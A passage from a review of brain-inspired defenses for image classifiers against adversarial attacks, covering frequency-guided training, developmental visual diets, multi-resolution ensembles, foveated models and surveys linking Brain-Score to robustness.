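AugMix and adversarial training at 1/255 produce the same low-frequency score, but adversarial training gives more than twice the robust accuracy. The network with the highest score used DeepAugment, another way of varying the training images, and it is also far less robust than the adversarially trained networks. Across all 48 networks, those with higher low-frequency scores tended to have higher robust accuracy, but relying on low frequencies isn't enough to match adversarial training.

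### Frequencies in the brain-guided networks

Shao and colleagues combined the two accounts in their 2026 follow-up on networks guided by human brain scans. They attacked the seven guided networks and the controls with PGD at 4/255, then measured the share of each successful attack's power in each frequency band. They compared these shares with those for the network without a neural head and checked whether the differences correlated with the gains in robustness.

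In the human channel, the rank correlation between the share of the attack's power in that band and the gain in robustness was 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 in the finest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles. Guidance from later brain areas thus seemed to move networks away from fine detail and toward both candidate bands. The correlation was also negative, at −0.67, from 7 to 14 cycles, which does not fit a simple contrast between low and high frequencies. These four results are not independent, because the shares add up to 100% and a drop in the finest octave has to appear as a rise somewhere else.

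This measure also differs from critical band masking. It shows which spatial frequencies a deliberate attack changes, whereas masking shows at which frequencies random noise does harm. A network could look humanlike on one test and not the other.

### Leaving one band intact

To test cause and effect, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on the same 50 ImageNet categories without any brain data, and used phase scrambling to control which frequencies were informative. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Outlines appear where many waves line up. Randomizing the phases leaves the amount of coarse and fine pattern unchanged but makes the object in the image unrecognizable.

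The researchers scrambled some frequencies and spared others, using a mask M between 0 and 1:

new phase = angle of [M × e^(iφ) + (1 − M) × e^(iρ)]

Here φ is the wave's original phase and ρ is a random one. Where M is 1, the wave stays in place, and where M is 0, it moves to a random position. Values in between give a mixture. The amplitudes never change.

Filtering out the unwanted frequencies is simpler than scrambling them, but it gave less precise control over which frequencies the networks relied on and did not improve robustness, even when it favored low frequencies. Shao and colleagues suggest that filtering only makes certain frequencies unavailable in some images, so the network can still learn to use them in others. Scrambling keeps those frequencies in the image but makes them misleading. Unlike either method, a fixed blurring layer removes fine detail when the network is in use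 as well as during training.

The human-channel mask was a bell curve with the μ and σ that Subramanian and colleagues had measured in people. The printed formula applies μ = 4.5 directly to the logarithm of the frequency and omits the starting point of 1.75 cycles. As written, it would center the mask at 22.6 cycles per image, below the human channel. This is probably a notation error, because the networks did come to rely more on the intended band.

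Most conditions had a weak version, which altered 30% of the training images, and a strong version, which altered 50%. In the condition with several blur masks, the listed probabilities add up to 31% for the weak version and 80% for the strong one. Shao and colleagues trained five networks for each version and attacked them with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The test images were ordinary photographs. The table also includes three later experiments, in which they spared each of two bands in turn or scrambled only one band.

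| What the altered training images kept intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The human channel | Lower, and lowest in the strong version |
| Frequencies below 3.5 cycles | About equal or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a 1.5-pixel blur would keep | About equal or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that blurs of various sizes would keep | About equal or slightly higher |
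| The human channel in some images, frequencies below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower, by more than in the row above |

The two blur masks were meant to clarify why training on blurred images had helped networks in earlier work. A 1.5-pixel blur leaves a 28-cycle pattern in a 224-pixel image at half strength, so those networks may have benefited from what remained of the human channel rather than from the low frequencies. In that case, sparing only the human channel should have helped most, but it made the networks easier to attack.

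Sparing the two bands in turn is perhaps the most informative condition. It increased reliance on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies, much as brain guidance does, and produced the frequency profile closest to that of the guided networks. But it made networks less robust, whereas brain guidance made them more robust. A similar frequency profile is therefore not enough to produce the gain in robustness.

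It is less certain that relying on the human channel is itself harmful. An image that keeps only the human channel has scrambled low frequencies, and scrambling the low frequencies alone also reduced robustness, so the damage might come from that loss. Sparing each band in turn doesn't rule this out, because each altered image kept only one band. Training on images that keep both the human channel and the low frequencies would be a fairer test. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness too, so the information in it seems to be of some use. Shao and colleagues did not report critical band masking for the new networks, so it is unclear whether any of them came close to a one-octave channel.

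### How much low frequencies explain

The new networks started from random weights, while the brain-guided ones had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues repeated the two most successful low-frequency conditions using the guided networks' training procedure. The network that favored frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted toward low frequencies about twice as much as the guided networks did, but it was no more robust than any of them. The one trained with several blur masks shifted up to four times as much and was about as robust as the network guided by brain area LO.

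Shao and colleagues call these gains modest and conclude that low frequencies are unlikely to be the main reason brain guidance works. They are probably right, but the size of the shift is not decisive evidence. Li and colleagues found that too much blurring hurts accuracy on corrupted images, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that among adversarially trained networks, robustness rises and then falls as reliance on low frequencies grows. A large shift could therefore help less than a small one. A better test would shift a network toward low frequencies by exactly as much as brain guidance does.

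The result for the mixed blur masks is more encouraging for engineers than "modest" suggests, because the altered photographs matched LO guidance, one of the more effective kinds, without any brain scans. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, had reported that no frequency bias improved robustness. The full paper is more favorable to low frequencies, but neither document compares them with adversarial training, and the full paper does not use AutoAttack.

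Shao and colleagues also checked whether a network that uses humanlike frequencies represents images as the brain does. They used representational similarity analysis on 1,000 photographs to compare each network's last layer before the output with V1, V4 and TO. Most of the new networks matched the brain about as well as ordinary ones did. Strong training with several blur masks slightly improved the match to V1 and V4. The guided networks matched both areas far better, which is partly to be expected because they had been trained on scans from the same person. Even the ordinary networks matched TO fairly well, and no frequency condition clearly did better.

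Shao and colleagues suggest that training on chosen frequencies teaches a network which band to use, but not which patterns to extract from it. Two networks can rely on the same band but use different patterns within it, and only one of those patterns may be hard for an attacker to change. In this account, the guided networks rely more on certain frequencies because they have learned more brainlike features.

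The main limit they acknowledge is that altering the training images pushed each network as a whole toward one band. Neurons in the visual system prefer a variety of frequencies, even within a small region. The share that prefers low frequencies may grow along the ventral stream, but no area uses a single band. Some of this tuning may also come from the visual system's wiring rather than from visual experience. Building such variety into a network's units might work where altered photographs did not. A fixed blurring layer is a crude step in that direction, but Shao and colleagues point out that it also changes the gradients used in both training and white-box attacks, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the frequencies themselves.

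## Training on images degraded like a child's developing vision

Shao and colleagues altered their training images in the same way throughout training, but human vision changes a great deal as it develops. A newborn's acuity is about 20/600, which means it must be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal sight can see at 600. Sharpness, color vision and sensitivity to faint contrasts then improve over years. Some researchers think poor early vision is useful because it makes the visual system combine information from large parts of a scene before fine detail is available. They point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble noticing how facial features are arranged, even after surgery. That evidence is ambiguous because the cataracts also kept these children from seeing almost any patterns early in life.

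Human vision seems to become robust early. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition* (2022) compares 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and neural networks. The 4- to 6-year-olds already coped with distorted images better than networks trained on ImageNet, and the children relied on shape rather than texture. If poor vision in infancy is part of the reason, a network might benefit from training on images that start out degraded and gradually become normal.

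### Blur alone

Most early attempts imitated only the improvement in sharpness, and their networks tended to forget what they had learned from blurred images. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained MobileNet, a compact network, on ImageNet photographs that became sharper in stages. The network learned to recognize the blurriest photographs in the first stage, but its accuracy on them fell to 0% as soon as the second began. When the researchers kept some of the blurred photographs in every later stage, final accuracy was 32% on the blurriest photographs, but accuracy on sharp ones was 51% instead of 60%.

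In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) compared blurring all the training images, blurring a random half of them, and starting with strong blur and gradually reducing it. Gradually reducing the blur, which imitates visual development, raised shape bias the least. The other two methods raised it more but still left it far below the human level. Adding a VOneBlock to the front of the network made little difference.

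Neither group attacked its networks, but Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) attacked theirs in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), with strong blur for the first 13, weaker blur for the next 27 and sharp images after that. To prevent forgetting, they kept mixing in some images with the earlier levels of blur. PGD at 2/255 succeeded 50.37% of the time against this network and 54.31% against an ordinary one. Even the ordinary network's figure is suspiciously low, because Li and colleagues needed changes of only 1.34/255 on average to get a particular wrong label from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A stronger attack might erase the difference.

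Adding the blur schedule to adversarial training did not help against attacks. The attack's success rate was 21.01% without the blur and 21.36% with it. The error rate fell slightly on corrupted images, from 16.29% to 15.82%, but rose from 6.24% to 9.01% on clean ones.

The order of the images also seems to have mattered little. On corrupted images, the error rate was 24.60% for the ordinary network, 17.58% for the one trained on the blur schedule, and 18.02% for one trained with 20% of its images blurred throughout. Reversing the schedule raised the error rate to 35.98%, but this also meant blurring images for 187 of the 200 epochs, so the amount of blur increased greatly as well as the order changing.

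### Adding contrast and color

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the development of acuity, contrast sensitivity and color sensitivity at once. They fitted smooth curves to published measurements of these abilities in people from birth to age 25. Each training epoch corresponds to an age in months, and the curves determine how much to degrade the images at that age. They call this schedule the developmental visual diet, or DVD. They always tested the networks on images without this degradation.

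For sharpness, they apply a Gaussian blur with this standard deviation in pixels:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

Here w is the width of the image and x is the acuity written as a fraction. For a 224-pixel image at a newborn's acuity of 20/600, σ is 4 × 224/100, or about 9 pixels. Only patterns with fewer than about 5 cycles per image keep at least half their strength, so the human channel disappears. At 20/100, σ is 1.5 pixels, which preserves part of the human channel. At 20/20, σ is about 0.3 pixels, which leaves the image practically sharp.

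For contrast, they split the image into waves with a Fourier transform and delete every wave weaker than a threshold:

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, which is usually the constant one that sets the image's average brightness. C is contrast sensitivity at age t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings that the researchers choose. In one version of the diet, β is 0.0001. If C is 0 at birth, the threshold removes every wave with less than 0.01% of the strongest wave's power, which is 1% of its amplitude because power is the square of amplitude. When C reaches 0.75, the amplitude cutoff falls to 0.5%.

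Blur removes all fine detail, whether faint or strong. The contrast threshold removes faint patterns at any spatial frequency and keeps strong ones, which often belong to the outlines of large objects. For color, the pipeline mixes the photograph with a gray copy of itself and reduces the share of gray as the simulated child ages.

The human measurements set the shape of these curves, but not the strength or duration of the degradation. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of β, λ and the number of months per epoch on a smaller dataset, and picked three that balanced accuracy and shape bias differently. The diet is therefore partly modeled on childhood and partly engineered, and the researchers warn against treating it as an accurate picture of what infants see.

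### Shape bias near the human level

The main experiments trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Shape bias here is the median over the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test.

| Training | Months of development per epoch | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 34% | 62.99% |
| DVD-P (favors performance) | 4 | 70% | 65.03% |
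| DVD-B (balanced) | 2 | 83% | about 58.7% |
| DVD-S (favors shape) | 1 | 90% | shown only in a chart |

DVD-S has a shape bias within the range of people, who average 88% at ages 4 to 6 and about 96% as adults. DVD-P doubled the shape bias and slightly improved accuracy, which is unusual because networks trained to favor shape generally lose some accuracy. The balanced version of the diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers.

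The researchers chose the three versions partly by their scores on the cue-conflict test, so those scores may slightly overstate how well the method works. Results on a separate test, IllusionBench, are more reassuring. Its scenes are arranged so that their parts form a larger shape, such as a cat. DVD-S, trained on ImageNet, named the hidden shape 36.21% of the time, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.32% for one trained on style-transferred images. A network can therefore do well on the cue-conflict test without being good at recognizing overall shape, so a better grasp of shape might still help against attacks even though stylized training did little.

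Lu and colleagues trained networks on each part of the diet alone and in combination. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, and blur with color gave 44%. Contrast alone gave 73%, compared with 85% for all three together in this experiment. Each figure comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between contrast and blur. The gap may explain why the blur-only schedules had achieved so little. Smoother versions of the threshold gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on the abrupt cutoff.

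The order of the images mattered too. A control network received the same mixture of degraded images, but with the sensitivity values shuffled in time. From the equivalent of about 20 months of age onward, its shape bias was consistently lower than that of the network trained in chronological order. The chronological network also kept its shape bias as the images became normal. This is surprising because the networks of Avberšek and colleagues lost theirs, and DVD-B, at two months per epoch, reaches age 25 halfway through training and presumably trains on nearly unaltered images after that.

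Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, provide independent evidence that the order of training matters. They trained networks without labels on videos of objects, using schedules for color and blur and a rule that neighboring frames should have similar representations. On corrupted images, networks trained with the color schedule alone had a mean corruption error of 84.8% in the natural order and 87.3% when the schedule was shuffled. Combining both schedules with the rule gave an error of 72.0%, and shuffling this combination did more harm than shuffling either schedule alone.

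However, Cai and colleagues' networks did not become strongly shape-biased. After a further phase of standard training, shape bias ranged from 19% to 45% across four kinds of network, compared with 19% to 41% for standard training alone. They did not include a contrast schedule, so this result fits the view that contrast produces most of the increase in shape bias. They used only three categories for this test and a slightly different formula, so a direct comparison is rough. Their benchmarks don't include adversarial attacks.

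### Attacks of a quarter of a brightness level

Lu and colleagues attacked DVD-B with three white-box methods. FGSM and PGD limit the change to each pixel value. FGM takes a single step, like FGSM, but seems to limit the overall size of the change across the image instead. The table shows accuracy at the strongest setting of each attack.

| Attack | Strongest budget | Ordinary training | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|
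| FGSM | 0.001 per pixel value | 17% | 40% |
| PGD | 0.001 per pixel value | 11% | 39% |
| FGM | 0.3 in overall length | 13% | 32% |

The large gains are against attacks with tiny budgets. The paper doesn't state the scale of its pixel values, but it describes adversarially trained comparison networks with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, almost the same as in the weakest attack on the VOneNets. The usual 4/255 is nearly 16 times as large. The FGM budget is no more demanding, since a length of 0.3 spread evenly over a 224×224 color image changes each value by about a fifth of a level.

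Robustness to such small changes may not carry over to larger ones. The modified VOneNet that Piper and colleagues tested kept 86% of its clean accuracy at 1/1020 but had only 1.2% robust accuracy at 4/255. DVD-B kept about two thirds of its clean accuracy, assuming the researchers attacked the ecoset version. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it gives no reason to expect DVD-B to withstand an attack at 4/255.

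Lu and colleagues do not report results for AutoAttack or for an attack designed against their method. This matters less than it did for the VOneNets or Borji's edge maps, because all the degradation happens during training and the finished network is a plain ResNet-50, with no noise, filter or threshold that could spoil the gradients. PGD also lowered accuracy slightly more than the single-step FGSM did, as a stronger attack should. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain, and anyone could run standard AutoAttack on the network at 4/255. No other group seems to have published such a test or repeated the original attacks.

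The paper also reports improved resistance to "black-box attacks", but these are Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, which is random and not optimized against the network. At the highest setting, the Gaussian and uniform noise is also very strong, with an overall length of 100, which would change a typical pixel value by about 66 levels out of 255. DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network under Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under impulse noise. These are good results for robustness to corruptions, and they fit the results for the 16 other kinds of degradation that the researchers tested, but they provide little evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks.

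### Why the contrast schedule might help

Of the three parts, contrast also helped most against attacks. Robustness rose from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, as shape bias did. Lu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the networks' use of overall shape. But the three versions also differ in how long and how strongly they degrade the images, and those differences could raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

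A simpler explanation is that small perturbations consist of weak waves. If an attacker changes every pixel value of a mid-gray photograph by 4/255 and the change is spread evenly over all frequencies, each wave in the change has about 0.014% of the amplitude of the photograph's strongest wave. The newborn threshold removes all waves below about 1%. A network that first learns to classify without weak waves may continue to give them less weight, which would make it less sensitive to small perturbations. This effect would not depend on the threshold's resemblance to infant vision.

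Attacking the shuffled network would help settle how much imitating development matters. This network trained on the same degraded images as DVD-B but developed less shape bias. If it proved equally robust, the robustness would likely come from removing weak waves, and neither the developmental order nor the extra shape bias would be necessary. Lu and colleagues report only shape results for this control.

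### Compared with adversarial training

Lu and colleagues call the diet "a competitive alternative" to adversarial training, which is fair for noise and most other degradations. Under the strongest impulse noise, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the adversarially trained networks. It did as well or better on most natural degradations, though not on JPEG compression. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computation as DVD-B's training.

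The researchers reported that the adversarially trained networks did well against white-box attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper's results give an idea of the likely gap. Their ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 0.5/255 kept 88% of its clean accuracy under PGD at that budget, about twice the strongest PGD budget used on DVD-B.

The diet might still be a useful addition because it seems to offer a small gain for little extra computation. DVD-P was more robust than the ordinary network and slightly more accurate on clean images. Lu and colleagues did not report combining the diet with adversarial training. Raj and colleagues tried such a combination and found no benefit against attacks, but blur was the only degradation they used.

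## Combining several resolutions of one image

A network on the developmental diet sees degraded images early in training and sharp ones later. By contrast, an adult sees blurred and sharp views together, because only the fovea, a small central patch of the retina, picks up fine detail, and the eyes keep moving it around the scene. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) argue that people recognize an object from a stream of shifting views, while a network learns to label a fixed grid of pixels, and that attackers exploit this mismatch. They tried to reduce it by giving a classifier both blurred and sharp views of an image. For a few months, the resulting classifier appeared to rival the best adversarially trained networks.

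### The stack of copies

The defense copies a 32×32 CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarges the smaller copies to full size. Each copy gets its own random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. The shifts imitate microsaccades, the tiny involuntary jumps the eyes make even when a person stares at one spot. The defense then stacks the four copies, each with three color channels, into one 12-channel input for the network to classify.

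The coarse copies make fine patterns less useful to an attacker. Each value in the 4 × 4 copy represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels. If that value is the block's average, an attacker limited to changing each pixel by 8/255 can shift it by the full 8/255 only by changing all 64 pixels by that amount in the same direction. Raising half of the pixels and lowering the other half by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. The noise also has a standard deviation roughly three to six times the attacker's limit.

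### A vote among layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a simple classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. When they attacked a ResNet-152 so that its final layer gave the wrong label, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right one. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly fooled layers at a similar depth. Combining the layers' predictions by vote should therefore make the network harder to fool. But each of these attacks targeted a single layer, and an attacker who knows about the vote would target many at once.

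Averaging the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the rest. The CrossMax rule instead first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class. Finally, it takes the median score for each class and picks the class with the highest median. In this made-up example, three predictors classify an attacked photograph of a cat, and the attack has fooled the third.

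| Predictor | Cat, dog, truck: original scores | Cat, dog, truck: after both subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −5 |
| Second | 4, 3, 1 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Third (fooled) | 1, 2, 12 | −11, −9, 0 |
| Combined | Mean: 3.3, 2.7, 4.3 | Median: 0, −1, −3 |

Taking the mean gives "truck", while CrossMax gives "cat". When CrossMax combines predictions from the layers of one network, it uses a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

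### The reported accuracies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random outputs, at 8/255.

| ResNet-152 with | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of resolutions | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Stack and vote among layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
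| Three such networks combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| Three, with light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

These results were remarkable for a method that needs no adversarial training, since the best robust accuracies on RobustBench were 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and about 42.7% for CIFAR-100. The results were also rough, because those for CIFAR-10 come from 128 images, which gives the 71.88% a margin of error of about eight points either way.

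The same tables list lower accuracies for the individual stages of the attack. For the three combined networks on CIFAR-100, the last stage gives 37.32% instead of 48.16%, which would put them below the best adversarially trained network. The higher figure apparently comes from classifying the finished attacked images again. The network draws new noise each time, so an image that fooled it during the attack may not fool it again. This is a defensible way to score a random classifier, but the networks on the leaderboard don't get a second attempt at each attacked image.

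### Attacks that people can read

The defense is based on what Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the interpretability-robustness hypothesis, the idea that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. This is plausible. If the easiest way to change a model's answer from "pear" to "apple" is to draw apples, a faint meaningless pattern shouldn't be enough.

Attacks on networks that combine several resolutions produce images that look meaningful. With a very large perturbation budget of 128/255, one attack added an edge that divided a pear into two apples, and another turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. When started from a plain gray image, the same procedure produced recognizable pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes. With an ordinary network, it produces patterns that look like noise.

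### The re-evaluation

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) reported that attacks adapted to the defense reduced its robust accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explained that this version contained a serious mistake. Each round of the attack stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but later rounds started from the already altered image, so the changes added up to about 23.6/255 after three rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty, which anyone would notice. Zhang and Tramèr, the first and senior authors of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, acknowledged the error.

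Fort ran his own attacks within the proper limit against a stronger version of the defense that used all 54 layers he had trained classifiers on. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues published a corrected version in February 2025, with Schlarmann, Croce and Hein as additional authors. Robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100, this time at 8/255. The mistake had made the defense look worse than it was, but most of the claimed robustness was still gone after the correction. Fort's figure does little to change that conclusion, since it is only an upper limit and is less than half of what adversarial training achieves.

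The first test had overestimated the defense because the random inputs and CrossMax both caused gradient masking. CrossMax makes each class's score depend on only a few layers at a time, and a small change to the image can alter which ones. The gradient therefore gives an attacker little information about the other layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered this switching between layers a strength of CrossMax.

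They had also checked whether CrossMax was masking the gradient. In one model, replacing the high-ranking score with an ordinary mean lowered robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they took the moderate size of the drop as a sign that CrossMax was not masking it. But the model still had its random inputs, so the check could not rule out that those were masking the gradient.

### What survives

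An undefended network would have robust accuracy near zero at this budget, so 10.9% is an improvement, though a small one for such an elaborate defense. The attack images are still readable, but this now counts against the hypothesis, because the design that produces them fails on most attacked images.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest how both can be true. They also got readable pictures from models without the defense, including ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They did so by building the change to the image from several resolutions at once and adding noise and shifts during the search. The way an attack searches can thus make its images readable. The defended network builds multiple resolutions, noise and shifts into its input, so every gradient has to pass through them. Readable images show what one search found, and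 less readable changes that are just as small may also fool the network.

Fort defends the idea differently. At a lecture, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the model with perturbations within 8/255, along with a short list of possible labels. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If an attack changes what people see, it is odd to blame the model for giving the same answer. But this argument explains the fall from 47.9% to 13.6% only if people would also misread most of the images behind it, and two examples with a limited choice of answers can't show that. CIFAR images are also small, which makes them easier to misread than ordinary photographs.

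### Defenses modeled on the fovea

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested two designs that imitate the fovea more literally. The "retinal" design samples pixels densely around a fixation point and sparsely farther away. The "cortical" design takes four crops of increasing size around the point, shrinks the larger three to the size of the smallest, and processes each crop in its own branch. Both designs average their predictions over five fixation points.

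Reddy and colleagues mostly used PGD with 5 steps, and sometimes 20, passing gradients through the whole model. Accuracy under attack rose by up to about 30 points at budgets up to roughly 5/255, but the gain depended heavily on the attack and the dataset and disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, both the retinal and cortical designs were less robust than an adversarially trained network. Clean ImageNet accuracy was 62.90% for the retinal design and 56.32% for the cortical one, compared with 61.28% for a network that averaged five ordinary crops.

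Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, blur the image instead of resampling it. Their method, R-Blur, adds noise, then blurs each pixel and drains its color according to its distance from the fixation point. The width of the blur in pixels is:

σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − D)

W is the width of the image and D is the estimated sharpness of human vision at that distance. In a 224-pixel image, σ reaches about 11 pixels, slightly more than the blur Lu and colleagues used to simulate a newborn's vision. At test time, a model of human gaze supplies five fixation points, and the network averages its predictions for them.

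Shah and Raj gave R-Blur a tougher test than most defenses in this group received. They used 25 steps of APGD, the improved form of PGD in AutoAttack. They froze the noise so that randomness wouldn't hinder the attack, and found that using more steps or averaging gradients barely strengthened it. They also fixed each image's fixation points before the attack, so they did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the gaze model. The table shows their ImageNet results, with accuracy under attack averaged over several perturbation budgets.

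| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal sampling, as in Reddy and colleagues | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur lost more clean accuracy than adversarial training and was less than half as robust, though it handled corruptions best. The attacks used small per-pixel budgets, from about 0.5/255 to 2/255, and at 1/255 R-Blur's accuracy on the larger datasets had already fallen to about 20%. Retinal sampling, which had looked promising against short PGD attacks, gave almost no robustness in these tests.

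The training noise contributed most to R-Blur's robustness, as noise did in the V1 models, followed by the blur that varied with distance from the fixation point. Blurring the whole image equally helped very little, so the fovea-like layout seems to matter.

Shah and Raj have one piece of evidence that gradient masking can't explain. They classified each of 200 test images under 100,000 random draws of noise and used the votes to calculate a distance within which the majority label almost certainly can't change. The share of images certified this way was close to the accuracy under attack. When trained without noise, R-Blur kept more than half of its certified accuracy. However, the distances are small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, would alter each value by only a third to two thirds of a brightness level.

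A newer design moves the fixations inside a transformer, a network that divides the image into patches called tokens. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) give each token information from its surroundings at three scales. Each block then selects which tokens to process and passes the rest along unchanged. On 100 ImageNet classes, they report an average improvement of 27% over DeiT, an ordinary transformer, across 12 kinds of attack. But each token is either selected or not, so a proper test needs a smooth approximation in place of the selection step's gradient, as with the edge detector in Borji's defense.

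*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) argues that most brain-inspired defenses borrow from the cortex and neglect the structure of the retina. It proposes a filter based on gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neighboring cells. Piper and colleagues' results give this argument some support because their retina and thalamus stage alone did about as well as their V1 model.

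### The cost of looking several times

With five fixations, R-Blur passes each image through the network five times, and it also has to run its gaze model. The multi-resolution stack avoids repeated passes because the copies enter together as extra channels, but its best reported results required three networks. Akkaya and colleagues' transformer needs one pass. With a target of processing half the tokens in each block, it uses 34.57% fewer operations than DeiT and has slightly higher clean accuracy (81.9% against 80.9%).

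Averaging a network's predictions over several versions of an image adds little robustness by itself. Shah and Raj did this for an ordinary ResNet, using five rotated, shifted or skewed copies of each image, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to only 2.0%. For networks that are already robust, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) reports that averaging over crops and mirror images raises accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.29 on CIFAR-100, without retraining or a model of the eye.

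Complicated defenses also take a lot of computation to test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan needed several hours on a high-end graphics processor to attack 1,024 small images, and in most cases they used the slower attack for randomized models on only 128 images.

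## Whether humanlike models and robust models are the same models

Researchers test each defense described so far by changing a network in one way and then attacking it. They can also score many existing networks for resemblance to people and for robustness, and check whether the two scores rise together. They need to check both whether humanlike networks are robust and whether robust networks are humanlike, because the first could be true even if the second were not.

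### A survey of 118 networks

Hoak and colleagues began with the 434 models that have Brain-Score results. Only 197 were publicly available, and 72 of those no longer loaded or were incompatible with ImageNet. They also dropped the VOne models, which would not run under AutoAttack, leaving 118. They attacked these on ImageNet photographs at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, and compared the resulting accuracies with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks.

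They first averaged the benchmarks within each of Brain-Score's three groups.

| Benchmarks averaged | Variance in robust accuracy explained, at most | Budgets with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioral | 7.1% | 0.25/255 |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so 13% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. If both scores follow bell curves, the more brain-like of two randomly chosen models is also the more robust one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The engineering benchmarks did best, but they mostly measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images rather than resemblance to a person or a brain.

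Correlations differed widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Those for the neural benchmarks tended to be positive and stay steady as the budget grew. Many behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so models that better reproduced human responses were often easier to fool.

A likely reason is that larger perturbation budgets increasingly separate adversarially trained networks from other networks. At 0.25/255, ordinary networks still classify many images correctly, so the differences among them matter. At 1/255, most of them probably classify few images correctly. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on some distorted images that people handle well, such as low-contrast ones, so they would score badly on behavioral tests that include them.

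### Which way the texture benchmarks point

The benchmarks that best predicted robust accuracy all involved texture. Two measure how well a model predicts the responses of V1 and V2 neurons to pictures of natural textures, and three others come from cue-conflict tests, which use images such as the cat with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues describe all of them as measuring "selectivity towards texture", and their conclusion refers to a preference for texture over shape. A reader could easily infer that networks relying on texture are more robust.

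The cue-conflict scores indicate the opposite. The paper's results section explains that they rise when a model classifies an image by its shape, so the positive correlations mean that networks relying on shape tended to be more robust. The V1 and V2 benchmarks don't measure whether a network relies on shape or texture, because a network can predict how neurons respond to textures and still classify objects by their outlines.

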